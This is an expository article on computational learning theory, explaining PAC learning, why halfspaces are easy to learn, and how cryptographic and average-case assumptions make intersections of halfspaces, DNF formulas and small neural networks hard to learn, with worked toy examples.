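# Hardness of learning beyond linear predictors and the success of neural network training

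## What does it mean to learn a class efficiently, and why are linear predictors the benchmark?

Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies which prediction rules an algorithm can find from examples, and how much data and computing time this takes. Its simplest success is the halfspace, or linear predictor, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. When some halfspace labels all the data correctly, fast algorithms can find one, however the inputs are distributed.

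Classes only slightly richer than linear predictors can be hard to learn. Two examples are intersections of halfspaces, which answer "yes" only when every halfspace does, and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Under assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory, researchers have proved that no efficient algorithm learns these classes on every distribution of data, even if it may output any predictor. With noisy labels, the same is true of a single halfspace. Yet engineers routinely and successfully train much larger networks with gradient descent, a simple local method. Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, called this a gap between theory and practice, because training is provably hard at depth two, while practitioners of the time were successfully training networks up to twenty layers deep. Blum (2022), in *Computational Hardness of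 Learning*, described reconciling the two as a major challenge for the field. The challenge remains, and Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, argues that proofs about linear and simple nonlinear models are not enough to explain what deep learning does in practice.

### Probably approximately correct

The standard definition of learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). Valiant wanted a precise account of acquiring a rule without anyone programming it in. In the definition's present form, the learning algorithm receives examples (x, y) drawn independently from a distribution D that it does not know, where x has d coordinates and the label y is +1 or −1. A predictor's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from D. An algorithm learns a class of classifiers in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") sense if, for every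 D and all small numbers ε and δ, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a predictor with error at most ε.

The two parameters, ε and δ, allow for two kinds of bad luck. Kearns, Li and colleagues illustrate them in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* with an algorithm that learns to tell lions from other animals. Midget lions might exist but be so rare that none appears in the training data, so the algorithm wrongly learns that all lions are large. This mistake causes few errors, because few future lions are midgets, and ε allows for those errors. It might also happen that every lion in the sample came from a circus and could walk on two legs. A rule based on this skill would fail on most lions, and δ caps the probability of drawing such an unrepresentative sample.

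Efficient learning also requires the algorithm to finish in a number of steps polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target rule. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) add that the output predictor must take no longer to run than the training did. Otherwise, an algorithm could "learn" instantly by storing the data and putting off all the work until someone asks for a prediction.

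Some further distinctions decide what any given hardness theorem means.

- In the *realizable* setting some member of the class labels all the data correctly. In the *agnostic* setting there is no such promise, and the algorithm must reach error OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best member of the class.
- A *proper* learner must output a member of the class. An *improper* learner may output any predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently.
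- A *weak* learner only has to beat a coin flip by a small margin, say with error 1/2 − 1/d. Hardness of weak learning is therefore a very strong statement.

A class is *hard* to learn if no polynomial-time algorithm learns it. All the general theorems showing that a class is hard rest on an unproved assumption. This is unavoidable because, as Kearns and colleagues note, every reasonable class would be learnable if P = NP. (P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.) Hardness is also a worst-case property, meaning that each efficient algorithm fails on some target in the class and some distribution. A class can therefore be hard even if most of its members are easy to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes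 Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) makes this point about neural networks.

### Enough data is not enough

The number of examples is rarely the obstacle to efficient learning. A standard measure of how many examples a class requires is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in d dimensions, it is d + 1. Given a number of examples proportional to (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε², the class member that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error within ε of the lowest error in the class.

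Neural networks pass this test. *Agnostic Learning and Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) collects bounds showing that a network of threshold units with E adjustable weights has VC dimension of order E log E. Shalev-Shwartz points out that a network of size about T² can represent any function that a computer can evaluate in T steps, and that about T² examples are enough to identify a good one. If we ignore computation time, a polynomial amount of data would therefore be enough to learn nearly everything worth learning.

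The learner still has to find the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes, and that search can be impractical. *Understanding Machine Learning* illustrates this with the class of all C++ programs of at most 1,000 bits. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, roughly 100,000 examples suffice to pick out a program nearly as good as the best. But the obvious way to pick it is to try all 2^1000 candidates, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Every hardness result in this subject concerns the computation needed for the search, rather than the number of examples.

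### Why clean halfspaces are easy

A halfspace with weights w₁, …, w_d and threshold b classifies an example with label y correctly exactly when y(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d − b) is positive. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no prediction, so we can require this quantity to be at least 1 instead of more than 0. Each example then gives one linear inequality, because the data are fixed and only the weights and threshold are unknown. Finding values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is linear programming, and polynomial-time algorithms for it have existed for decades.

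Five points in the plane show the whole procedure:

| Point | Label | Inequality | Score with w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | + | 2w₁ + 2w₂ − b ≥ 1 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | + | 3w₁ + w₂ − b ≥ 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | − | b − w₂ ≥ 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | − | b − w₁ ≥ 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | − | b ≥ 1 | −2 |

The choice w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 2 satisfies all five constraints, so the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 separates the positive points from the negative ones. This method doesn't depend on the distribution that produced the points, and with a thousand coordinates the linear program has more unknowns but the same form. Since the VC dimension of halfspaces is only d + 1, a halfspace that fits a moderately large sample will also predict well. Solving the linear program is therefore an efficient, proper learning algorithm for the realizable case.

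The same method works if we replace the raw coordinates with any fixed list of features, such as all products x_ix_j, and look for a halfspace over those features. The problem remains convex, so a search that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a bad solution. Wang shows that for the hinge loss, a standard training objective, and a sample that contains both labels, the objective is guaranteed to be convex in the weights only if the predictor's score is linear in them, up to an added constant. The guarantee therefore no longer holds when the features themselves have adjustable weights. This is why linear predictors over fixed features are the usual benchmark for neural networks, and recent work such as *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) still measures what networks add by what such predictors cannot do.

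Some classes can be learned efficiently, but not with linear predictors. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. Linear predictors would need at least 2^d fixed features to learn parities, yet Gaussian elimination learns them quickly from clean data because each example is a linear equation modulo 2.

### One more halfspace

Now add a sixth point to the example, (4, 4), with a negative label. The positive point (2, 2) lies exactly halfway between the negative points (0, 0) and (4, 4), so any halfspace that rejects both of them rejects (2, 2) as well. The linear program has no solution. Two halfspaces together manage it easily:

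g₁ = sign(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

g₂ = sign(6 − x₁ − x₂)

output = sign(g₁ + g₂ − 1)

When both tests output +1, the last line is sign(1), which means "yes". When either outputs −1, the sum is at most −1, so the result is "no". The point (2, 2) passes both tests, (0, 0) fails the first, and (4, 4) fails the second.

These three lines are a neural network. It has two hidden units with input weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and thresholds 2 and −6, and one output unit with weights (1, 1) and threshold 1. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) generalizes this to the AND of m halfspaces by adding their ±1 outputs and subtracting m − 1. So every intersection of halfspaces is a depth-two network, and if intersections are hard to learn then depth-two networks are too.

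Linear programming no longer applies directly when the predictor is an intersection of two halfspaces. A positive point must lie in both halfspaces, which gives two linear inequalities, but a negative point must lie outside at least one, and the data do not reveal which. If we knew which halfspace should reject each negative point, we could find the two halfspaces with two separate linear programs. There are 2^m ways to assign m negative points to the halfspaces, but in the plane a line can split m points in only about m² ways, so a computer can try them all. In d dimensions the number of splits grows roughly like m^d, which makes exhaustive search infeasible once d is large.

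Practitioners instead use gradient descent. They replace the sign function, which is flat almost everywhere, with a function that has a useful slope, such as the ReLU, max(0, z), and choose a loss that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Starting from random weights, the algorithm repeatedly computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The stochastic version (SGD) estimates this direction from a few examples at a time, so the computation per step does not grow with the size of the data set. The loss is not convex, because the output weights multiply quantities that depend on the hidden weights, and in general there is no guarantee that the process reaches a low loss.

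### Hard to write down, easy to predict

The oldest hardness results in the area concern proper learning, and it is easy to read too much into them. The standard cautionary example is the three-term DNF formula, an OR of three ANDs of Boolean variables or their negations, such as

(a AND b) OR (c AND d) OR e.

Deciding whether any three-term DNF fits a given set of labelled examples is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant used this to derive a hardness result for proper learning, with an argument that Shalev-Shwartz retells. If an efficient proper learner existed, we could run it on the uniform distribution over any sample of m examples, with ε below 1/m. A formula with error below 1/m makes no mistakes on the sample. So if a consistent formula exists, the learner very probably outputs one. If none exists, its output must get some example wrong, which is easy to check. This would give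 a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem, contrary to the common assumption that RP ≠ NP.

An improper learner escapes, because multiplying out the formula above gives

(a OR c OR e) AND (a OR d OR e) AND (b OR c OR e) AND (b OR d OR e).

This is a 3-CNF, an AND of clauses with at most three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Every three-term DNF can be rewritten as a 3-CNF in the same way, with a clause for each choice of one literal per term. Valiant's original paper already had an algorithm for learning 3-CNFs. It starts with the AND of all possible clauses of up to three literals, of which there are fewer than (2d)⁴. For each positive example, it deletes every clause that the example makes false. If the example has b = c = d = 1 and a = e = 0, it deletes the clause (a OR NOT b OR e) but keeps all four clauses of the target. The algorithm never deletes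 a clause of the target, because those clauses are true on every positive example. Its hypothesis can therefore err only by rejecting positive examples, and each time it does, the algorithm deletes at least one more surplus clause.

Learning with 3-CNFs instead of three-term DNFs takes more data. There are at most 27^d three-term DNFs, since each variable can appear plain, negated or not at all in each of the three terms. For d = 20, about 95 bits are enough to identify one. There are far more 3-CNFs. Zhao uses the bound 2^(8d³), which allows for 64,000 bits at d = 20, and the number of examples required by the standard argument grows in the same proportion. The increase is steep but polynomial, and using 3-CNFs replaces an NP-hard search with crossing clauses off a list.

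The same caution applies to the best-known early result about neural networks. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether any weights let a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit fit a given training set. Their proof encodes set splitting, the problem of dividing items into two groups so that no subset on a given list lies wholly inside one group. Each item becomes a coordinate. The origin is a positive point, each item's unit vector is a negative point, and each subset gives a positive point with 1s in its members' positions.

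With three items and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the positive points are (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), and the three unit vectors are negative. The split {1, 3} and {2} solves the puzzle and gives two halfspaces. The first, −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −1/2, rejects the unit vectors of items 1 and 3. The second, 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −1/2, rejects that of item 2. Both accept all three positive points. Conversely, a halfspace that accepts the origin but rejects the unit vector of every item in some subset must also reject their sum, which is that subset's positive point. So any pair of halfspaces that fits the data yields a valid split. Six extra points in three new dimensions then force the output unit to behave as an AND.

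This theorem is about finding weights for one particular network, and hence about proper learning. Blum and Rivest also give a case where the distinction matters. If the output unit computes an exclusive-or of the two hidden units instead of an AND, training is again NP-complete (for inputs with three possible values per coordinate). But for any data that such a network can fit, linear programming can find a single halfspace over the original inputs and all their pairwise products that fits the data too. This works because an exclusive-or depends only on whether the two hidden scores have the same sign, which is the sign of their product, and the product of two linear scores is quadratic. The method fails for an AND because the product is also positive when both scores are negative, though some other predictor might still work. To rule out every efficient predictor, a proof has to show that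 the labels themselves are hard to predict, not just that the right weights are hard to find.

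## Why are intersections of halfspaces and small networks hard to learn with any predictor?

Cryptography provides labels that are hard to predict even though a simple rule computes them. If a cipher is secure, nobody without the secret key can guess an encrypted bit from its ciphertext noticeably better than by flipping a coin, but anyone with the key can compute the bit quickly. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, used this to show that some classes cannot be learned by any efficient learner, even an improper one. Later researchers extended the hardness results to intersections of very few halfspaces and networks with very few hidden units, first by finding ciphers with simpler decryption rules and then by replacing ciphers with random logical formulas and pseudorandom generators.

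### Decryption as a learning problem

In public-key cryptography, Alice creates two keys. She publishes one, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps the other, which decrypts. Suppose that Bob encrypts a single bit and that Eve intercepts the ciphertext. (Encryption has to involve random choices, since Eve could otherwise encrypt 0 and 1 herself and see which result matches.) Kearns and Valiant treated Eve as a learning algorithm. If some class contains the decryption functions and has an efficient learner, she can proceed as follows:

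1. She flips a coin to choose a bit and encrypts it with the public key. The ciphertext and the bit form a labelled example.
2. She repeats this until she has as many examples as the learner needs. Decryption with Alice's secret key labels all of them correctly, so the data are realizable.
3. She runs the learner and obtains a predictor h that is right on new ciphertexts with probability at least 1/2 + 1/n^c, where n is the length of a ciphertext and c is a constant.
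4. She applies h to Bob's ciphertext. Bob produced it just as she produced hers, so h has the same chance of being right.

Eve has now broken the cipher, so if the cipher is secure, the learner cannot exist. The argument works for any form of h that Eve can evaluate in polynomial time, so it covers improper learners. It also covers weak learners, because any noticeable advantage over a coin flip is enough. *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov) extends the argument to ciphers that occasionally decrypt wrongly, provided such errors are too rare to appear among Eve's examples.

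Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob meet in advance to share a long table of random bits and combine each message bit with a fresh bit from the table. Eve cannot predict those messages either, but only because no short rule connects ciphertexts with messages. With a public-key cipher, a small circuit with the secret key built in computes every label. The counting bounds of the previous section therefore imply that a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to pick out a good predictor, so the difficulty is purely computational.

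Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas, for finite automata or for constant-depth threshold circuits could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem and to factor a family of large composite numbers. The only earlier result of this kind, by Oded Goldreich and colleagues in 1986, concerned arbitrary polynomial-size circuits, a far richer class. Constant-depth threshold circuits are neural networks with a fixed number of layers, but RSA decryption needs more than one hidden layer because it raises a number to a secret power modulo another number. To prove hardness for depth-two networks, researchers needed a cipher with a simpler decryption rule.

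### A cipher made of noisy equations

Klivans and Sherstov found such a rule in two ciphers designed by Oded Regev. The better known one uses the *learning with errors* problem (LWE). Someone picks a secret vector s of n numbers modulo q and publishes many pairs (a, b). Each a is a uniformly random vector, and b = a₁s₁ + … + a_ns_n + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. The task is to recover s or, in the decision version, only to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which b is also uniformly random.

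Gaussian elimination would find s quickly if the equations had no errors, just as it learns parities from clean data. It fails on LWE because it adds equations together, and the errors accumulate until they obscure s. Regev proved that a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of given vectors. Cryptographers believe this lattice problem is hard even for quantum computers (a later section examines the evidence).

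A toy version with q = 17 and n = 2 shows how the cipher works. Let Alice's secret be s = (3, 5). Her public key is a list of noisy equations, of which the second and fourth columns below are visible to Eve:

| Row | a | 3a₁ + 5a₂ mod 17 | Published b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 7) | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| 2 | (11, 4) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (5, 9) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | (14, 1) | 13 | 14 | +1 |

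To encrypt a 0, Bob adds up a random selection of rows, modulo 17. To encrypt a 1, he does the same and then adds 8, half the modulus rounded down, to the last number. If he encrypts a 1 with rows 1 and 3, the ciphertext consists of u = (7, 16) and w = 8 + 9 + 8 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Alice computes

v = w − 3u₁ − 5u₂ = 8 − 21 − 80 = −93,

which is 9 modulo 17, or 8 plus the total error of 1. If Bob instead encrypts a 0 with rows 1 and 4, the ciphertext is u = (16, 8) and w = 5. Alice obtains v = −83, which is 2 modulo 17 and equals the total error. She therefore outputs 1 when the remainder of v lies between 4 and 12, near the middle of the range, and 0 when it lies near 0 or 17.

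At realistic sizes, the total error must stay within this rule's tolerance. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, uses a modulus of n², roughly n log n equations and errors of typical size √n. With overwhelming probability over the choice of key, the total error then stays below an eighth of the modulus for every selection of rows.

A learner that predicts Bob's bits would solve the decision version of LWE. Given a list of pairs (a, b), we treat it as a public key, encrypt random bits with it, train the learner on some of the ciphertexts and test it on others. If the pairs come from noisy equations, the learner predicts the bits better than chance. If every b is uniformly random and the list is long enough, a ciphertext carries almost no information about the bit, so any predictor is right about half the time.

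### From intervals to halfspaces

Alice's rule is almost a linear predictor, because before she reduces it modulo 17, v is a weighted sum of the numbers in the ciphertext, with her secret as the weights. In the toy example, v can range from −128 to 16, and the correct output alternates in blocks along this range. For example, it is 0 from −4 to 3, 1 from 4 to 12, and 0 again from 13 to 16. There are nine blocks of 0s, centred half a unit below the multiples of 17 from −119 to 17. Decryption outputs 1 exactly when v lies outside all nine.

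No halfspace in u₁, u₂ and w can test whether v avoids a block in the middle of the range, but a quadratic inequality can. For the block near 17t, the test is

(v − 17t + 1/2)² > 16.

The left side is at most 12.25 inside the block and at least 20.25 outside it. For the encrypted 0 above, v = −83 is in the block near −85, so the test with t = −5 fails because its left side is 2.5² = 6.25. For the encrypted 1, v = −93 passes all nine tests. Decryption is therefore an AND of nine *degree-2 threshold functions*, each of which compares a quadratic polynomial with a threshold.

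Eve can turn these quadratic tests into halfspaces by enlarging the input. A quadratic polynomial in u₁, u₂ and w is a linear function of nine quantities: the three numbers, their squares and their three pairwise products. If Eve appends the squares and products to each ciphertext, each test becomes a halfspace. She doesn't need the key, because the new coordinates depend only on the ciphertext. For example, appending v² to a single number v gives a point on a parabola. A line can cut off any stretch of the parabola, so an intersection of half-planes can remove as many separate blocks as it has lines.

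Klivans and Sherstov use fewer blocks by writing the ciphertext in binary. Each bit's weight is a power of two times a secret number, and they can reduce this weight modulo q without changing the remainder of v. In the toy example, this raises the lower end of the range from −128 to −78 and cuts the number of tests from nine to six. In general, about n log q tests are enough.

Adding products of the bits as extra inputs also gets around an obstacle. An intersection of polynomially many halfspaces over the bits alone cannot compute parity, which is a special case of decryption: if all the weights are about half the modulus, v lands near 0 when an even number of bits are 1 and near the middle when an odd number are. With the extra inputs, such an intersection can compute decryption on the points whose extra coordinates really are products of the others. Data restricted to these points has an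 unusual distribution, but a PAC learner must succeed on every distribution.

A final step reduces the number of halfspaces relative to the dimension. If the construction needs n^c halfspaces in n dimensions, appending coordinates that are always 0 can raise the dimension to N = n^(c/ε), so that the number of halfspaces is N^ε. All sizes remain polynomial because c/ε is a constant. For any fixed ε > 0, an efficient learner for intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions would therefore give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems behind LWE. Regev's other cipher gives a similar result without quantum computers, for a special lattice problem in which one vector is much shorter than the rest.

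Every intersection of halfspaces is a depth-two network, so polynomial-size networks with a single hidden layer are also hard to learn. The theorem holds even when the halfspaces' integer weights are only polynomially large, so the hardness doesn't depend on very high-precision weights.

Under stronger assumptions about lattices, far fewer halfspaces are enough to make learning hard. Suppose that solving a lattice problem of size n takes time exponential in n. Eve can then increase the dimension N almost to 2^n, and her attack will still be fast enough to contradict the assumption. At that dimension, a number of halfspaces close to n is only about log N. Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, observes that Klivans and Sherstov's technique, at its strongest, rules out learning intersections of ω(log N) halfspaces, meaning any number that grows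 faster than log N.

Tiegel lowers the number of halfspaces to ω(log log N) by replacing the cipher with a distribution that hides a direction w. Along w, the positive examples form several narrow bumps and the negative examples form bumps in the gaps between them. In every other direction, all the data look like Gaussian noise. Researchers call this distribution "parallel pancakes". As with decryption, a learner would have to find a hidden weighted sum and then the blocks along it. An intersection of degree-2 threshold functions labels the points correctly. For log N halfspaces in N dimensions, Tiegel's lower bound on the running time is exp(Ω(log²N / log log N)), which grows faster than any polynomial in N.

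### Random labels and random formulas

Klivans and Sherstov could not apply their approach directly to DNF formulas of polynomial size, because Regev's ciphers use parity, which such formulas cannot compute. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) introduced a method that does not require a cipher.

An improper learner may fit a sample that no member of the class fits, as with three-term DNF formulas, so NP-hardness proofs do not rule out improper learning. Daniely and colleagues therefore replaced such samples with ones whose labels are random, because no learner can predict random labels it has not seen.

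A learner is unlikely to predict random labels well, even if it trains on a small part of the sample on which we test it. A fixed predictor errs on at most a quarter of m randomly labeled examples with probability at most 2^(−m/8). A learner that reads B bits, counting both its examples and its random choices, can output at most 2^B different predictors. If m = 16B, the probability that at least one of them errs on at most a quarter of the sample is therefore at most 2^B × 2^(−2B) = 2^(−B). We could then use an efficient learner to test whether labels are random, by training it on part of the sample and declaring the labels random if it errs on more than a quarter of the whole sample. If we believe the problem this test solves is hard, we should also believe that no such learner exists.

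The hard problem in this case concerns K-SAT formulas. Such a formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of K variables or their negations. If someone draws the clauses at random, and there are sufficiently many more clauses than variables, almost certainly no assignment of truth values satisfies them all. Refuting the formula means recognizing this efficiently, without ever rejecting a formula that does have a satisfying assignment. (Randomized algorithms may err with small probability.)

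Vardi recounts that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used this assumption in 2016 to prove that DNF formulas with ω(log n) terms are hard to learn. The reduction can use bundles of r clauses as examples. With probability one half, we draw the clauses from the formula we want to refute and label the bundle "satisfied". Otherwise, we generate r new random clauses and label the bundle "violated".

If some assignment ψ satisfies the whole formula, it satisfies every bundle with the first label. A new random clause with K = 3 is false under ψ with probability 1/8, so ψ satisfies all the clauses in a bundle of 100 new ones with probability (7/8)^100, or about one in 600,000. The rule "ψ makes some clause in the bundle false" therefore labels nearly all the examples correctly. This rule is a DNF formula with one term per clause in the bundle, where each term checks that ψ makes all K parts of that clause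 false, so a learner for DNF formulas will predict well. If the formula is instead random, bundles with the two labels have the same distribution, so the labels are effectively coin flips and the learner fails.

The length of the bundle determines the number of terms. A bundle needs slightly more than log n clauses so that the chance of a random bundle escaping violation is smaller than one over any polynomial in n, which ensures that mislabelled examples never matter.

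Daniely and colleagues point out that a hardness proof can start from a given learner and then choose a problem that defeats it, which is an advantage over cryptography, where a cipher has to resist every attacker. Their 2014 paper derived a stronger hardness result than their 2016 paper, covering intersections of ω(1) halfspaces, meaning any number that grows without bound. But it relied on a much stronger assumption about random constraints, which later turned out to be false.

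### Local pseudorandom generators

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, re-established the ω(1) bound under a different assumption. They start from Goldreich's proposal for stretching a short random string, an n-bit seed, into a longer string that looks random. For each output bit, the generator picks k positions in the seed at random and applies a fixed function P to the bits there. P and the positions are public, and only the seed is secret. They assume that for every constant s > 1 there are a constant k and a function P for which no efficient algorithm can reliably tell n^s output bits from coin flips.

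This is already a learning problem. The input is a list of k positions, the label is the output bit, and the rule that connects them is the secret seed. Daniely and Vardi encode each position as n bits, with a 0 at that position and 1s elsewhere, so that a small DNF formula can express the rule.

Take a seed of four bits, 1010, and let P be the exclusive-or of two bits (too simple to be secure, but easy to follow). The positions 1 and 4 become the strings 0111 and 1110. Write y for the bits of the first string and z for those of the second. The first position points to a seed bit equal to 1 exactly when it is neither 2 nor 4, which means that y₂ and y₄ are both 1. The second position points to a seed bit equal to 0 exactly when z₁ and z₃ are both 1. The output bit is therefore

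(y₂ AND y₄ AND z₁ AND z₃) OR (y₁ AND y₃ AND z₂ AND z₄).

The first term is true on 0111 and 1110, and the exclusive-or of the first and fourth seed bits is indeed 1. In general, the formula has one term for each input pattern on which P outputs 1, so it has at most 2^k terms.

We can use a learner for DNF formulas to test whether a string came from the generator. We train the learner with target error 10% on most of the string, hold back n bits, and answer "pseudorandom" if it mispredicts at most 20% of them. If the string came from the generator, we give this answer with probability at least 0.7. On a uniformly random string the learner's error will be close to 50%, so we almost certainly won't answer "pseudorandom".

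The learner is chosen first, and the polynomial number of examples it requires fixes s. The assumption then gives a constant k, and the target formula has at most 2^k terms, which is a constant number. A class that allows a growing number of terms will include this formula once n is large enough, however slowly the number grows. Learning DNF formulas with ω(1) terms is therefore hard. The hardness does not extend to a constant number of terms, because the clause-deleting algorithm of the previous section works for any constant number.

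The result also applies to intersections of halfspaces. Each term is an AND, so its negation is true when at least one of the listed bits is 0, and this condition defines a halfspace. The negation of a DNF formula with ω(1) terms is therefore an intersection of ω(1) halfspaces.

Depth-two ReLU networks can compute the formula as well. For a term with t bits, a hidden unit computes max(0, sum of the bits − (t − 1)), which is 1 when all the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Since the terms correspond to different patterns of seed bits, only one of them can be true at a time, and the network can simply add up the hidden units. So any growing number of hidden ReLU units is enough for hardness, again on a specially constructed input distribution. (Daniely and Vardi also have results for fixed distributions, including Gaussian inputs for networks with two hidden layers, which a later section takes up.)

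### DNF formulas from learning with errors

In November 2026, Vardi got around the parity obstacle and derived hardness of learning polynomial-size DNF formulas from LWE. Like Klivans and Sherstov, Vardi enlarged the input, this time until decryption needed to read only a few bits of it.

In the toy cipher, Alice needs 3u₁ modulo 17 to decrypt. Eve doesn't know that the multiplier is 3, but she can list the products of u₁ with all 17 possible multipliers, and do the same for u₂. Decryption then needs only three of the 35 numbers in the enlarged ciphertext: w, 3u₁ and 5u₂. For the encrypted 1, these are 8, 4 and 12, and 8 − 4 − 12 = −8, which is 9 modulo 17, as before. With five bits per number, the output depends on 15 of 175 bits.

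Longer tables further reduce the number of bits that decryption depends on. Eve can list all 289 combinations of two multipliers, such as 3u₁ + 5u₂, and decryption then depends on 10 of 1,450 bits. Because the correct remainders stay far from the boundary between 0 and 1, Vardi can also save more bits by rounding the entries.

A function that depends on only κ of its inputs is called a κ-*junta*. Any κ-junta can be written as a DNF formula with at most 2^κ terms, one for each pattern that produces a "yes", or as a decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves. This includes parity on κ bits. If LWE takes exponential time, then by Vardi's argument no algorithm learns decision trees with at most N leaves on N variables in time N^(o(log N / (log log N)²)). The best known algorithm takes N^(O(log N)), so this lower bound is close to the best possible.

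Vardi's survey of earlier work describes two other ways to show that polynomial-size DNF formulas are hard to learn. In 2010, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson combined an assumption about local generators with one about finding dense spots in random hypergraphs. In 2025, Applebaum and other colleagues used noisy equations modulo 2 that each have few variables.

The table sets out the main results for improper learning on arbitrary distributions:

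| Class | Size that is already hard | Assumption | Work and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | polynomial | RSA or related number-theoretic problems are hard | Kearns and Valiant, 1994 |
| Intersections of halfspaces, depth-two networks | n^ε halfspaces or hidden units | approximate shortest-vector problems in lattices are hard | Klivans and Sherstov, 2006 |
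| DNF formulas, intersections of halfspaces | ω(log n) terms or halfspaces | random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016 |
| DNF formulas, intersections of halfspaces, depth-two ReLU networks | ω(1) terms, halfspaces or hidden units | local pseudorandom generators exist | Daniely and Vardi, 2021 |
| Intersections of halfspaces | ω(log log n) halfspaces | lattice problems take exponential time, even on quantum computers | Tiegel, 2024 |
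| Juntas | ω(log log n · log log log n) relevant variables | LWE takes exponential time | Vardi, 2026 |
| Decision trees, DNF formulas | polynomially many leaves or terms | LWE takes exponential time (a weaker, subexponential bound is enough) | Vardi, 2026 |

### A constant number of halfspaces

All these theorems concern classes that grow with the dimension. They leave open whether an intersection of, say, ten halfspaces is hard to learn.

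Daniely and Vardi give a partial answer that relies on a specific generator proposed by Applebaum and Shachar Lovett. Its function P combines the exclusive-or of some seed bits with the majority vote of some others. If the generator is secure, learning an intersection of k halfspaces takes time at least proportional to n^(βk) for some constant β > 0. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every constant k would therefore need higher powers of n as k grows. Applebaum and Lovett's conjecture gives β = 1/11 for halfspaces and 1/21 for hidden ReLU units. The bound for halfspaces is trivial when k is 11 or less, because n^(k/11) is then at most n, the time it takes to read a single input.

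Tiegel proves a similar dependence on k without any assumption, but only for statistical query algorithms, which receive approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. To learn an intersection of k halfspaces in N dimensions, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or averages accurate to within N^(−Ω(k)). This doesn't rule out polynomial time when k is constant, and linear programming on all products of up to O(k) coordinates can learn Tiegel's hard examples in time N^(O(k)).

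It is not known whether intersections of two halfspaces are hard to learn when the learner may output any predictor. Proper learning is NP-hard, even if the learner may output an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces. For improper learning, Tiegel notes that there is neither a polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary distributions nor evidence of hardness, apart from some structural observations. The most important of these concerns the polynom-based method behind most successful algorithms in this area, which looks for a polynomial whose sign matches the labels, using products of coordinates as features. Sherstov's *Optimal Bounds for Sign-Representing the Intersection of Two Halfspaces by Polynomials* proves that some intersections of two halfspaces on n Boolean variables need a polynomial whose degree is proportional to n. The number of features is then exponential in n, and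 the method is no better than brute force.

This is a limit of one method, and a different method has since gone beyond it. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that learns intersections of two halfspaces on every distribution in time 2^(o(n)). Its running time is roughly 2^√n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The algorithm searches for a region in which one of the two halfspaces gives almost the same answer everywhere. This addresses the difficulty described in the previous section, that we can't tell from a negative example which halfspace excludes it.

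To find one, the algorithm first transforms the data so that a reasonable share of the points lie well away from the first halfspace's boundary. It then tries random directions to find one that is unusually well aligned with that halfspace's weight vector. Each direction succeeds with probability about 2^(−√n), so this takes about 2^√n attempts. If many of the distant points lie on the positive side, the algorithm keeps only the points far out in the chosen direction, almost all of which are inside the first halfspace. Their labels therefore depend only on the second halfspace, which linear programming can learn. If the distant points lie mostly on the negative side, the algorithm looks in the opposite direction, where nearly every label is negative.

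Outside the region, the algorithm outputs the more common label. The region may contain only a tiny fraction of the data, so the resulting predictor may barely beat chance. Boosting, a standard method, then combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, the exponent in the running time falls from 10,000 to 100. This is a large theoretical improvement, but the algorithm is still far too slow to run.

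A more elaborate version learns any Boolean function of k halfspaces in time 2^(√n · (log n)^O(k)). *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) notes that this running time is doubly exponential in k.

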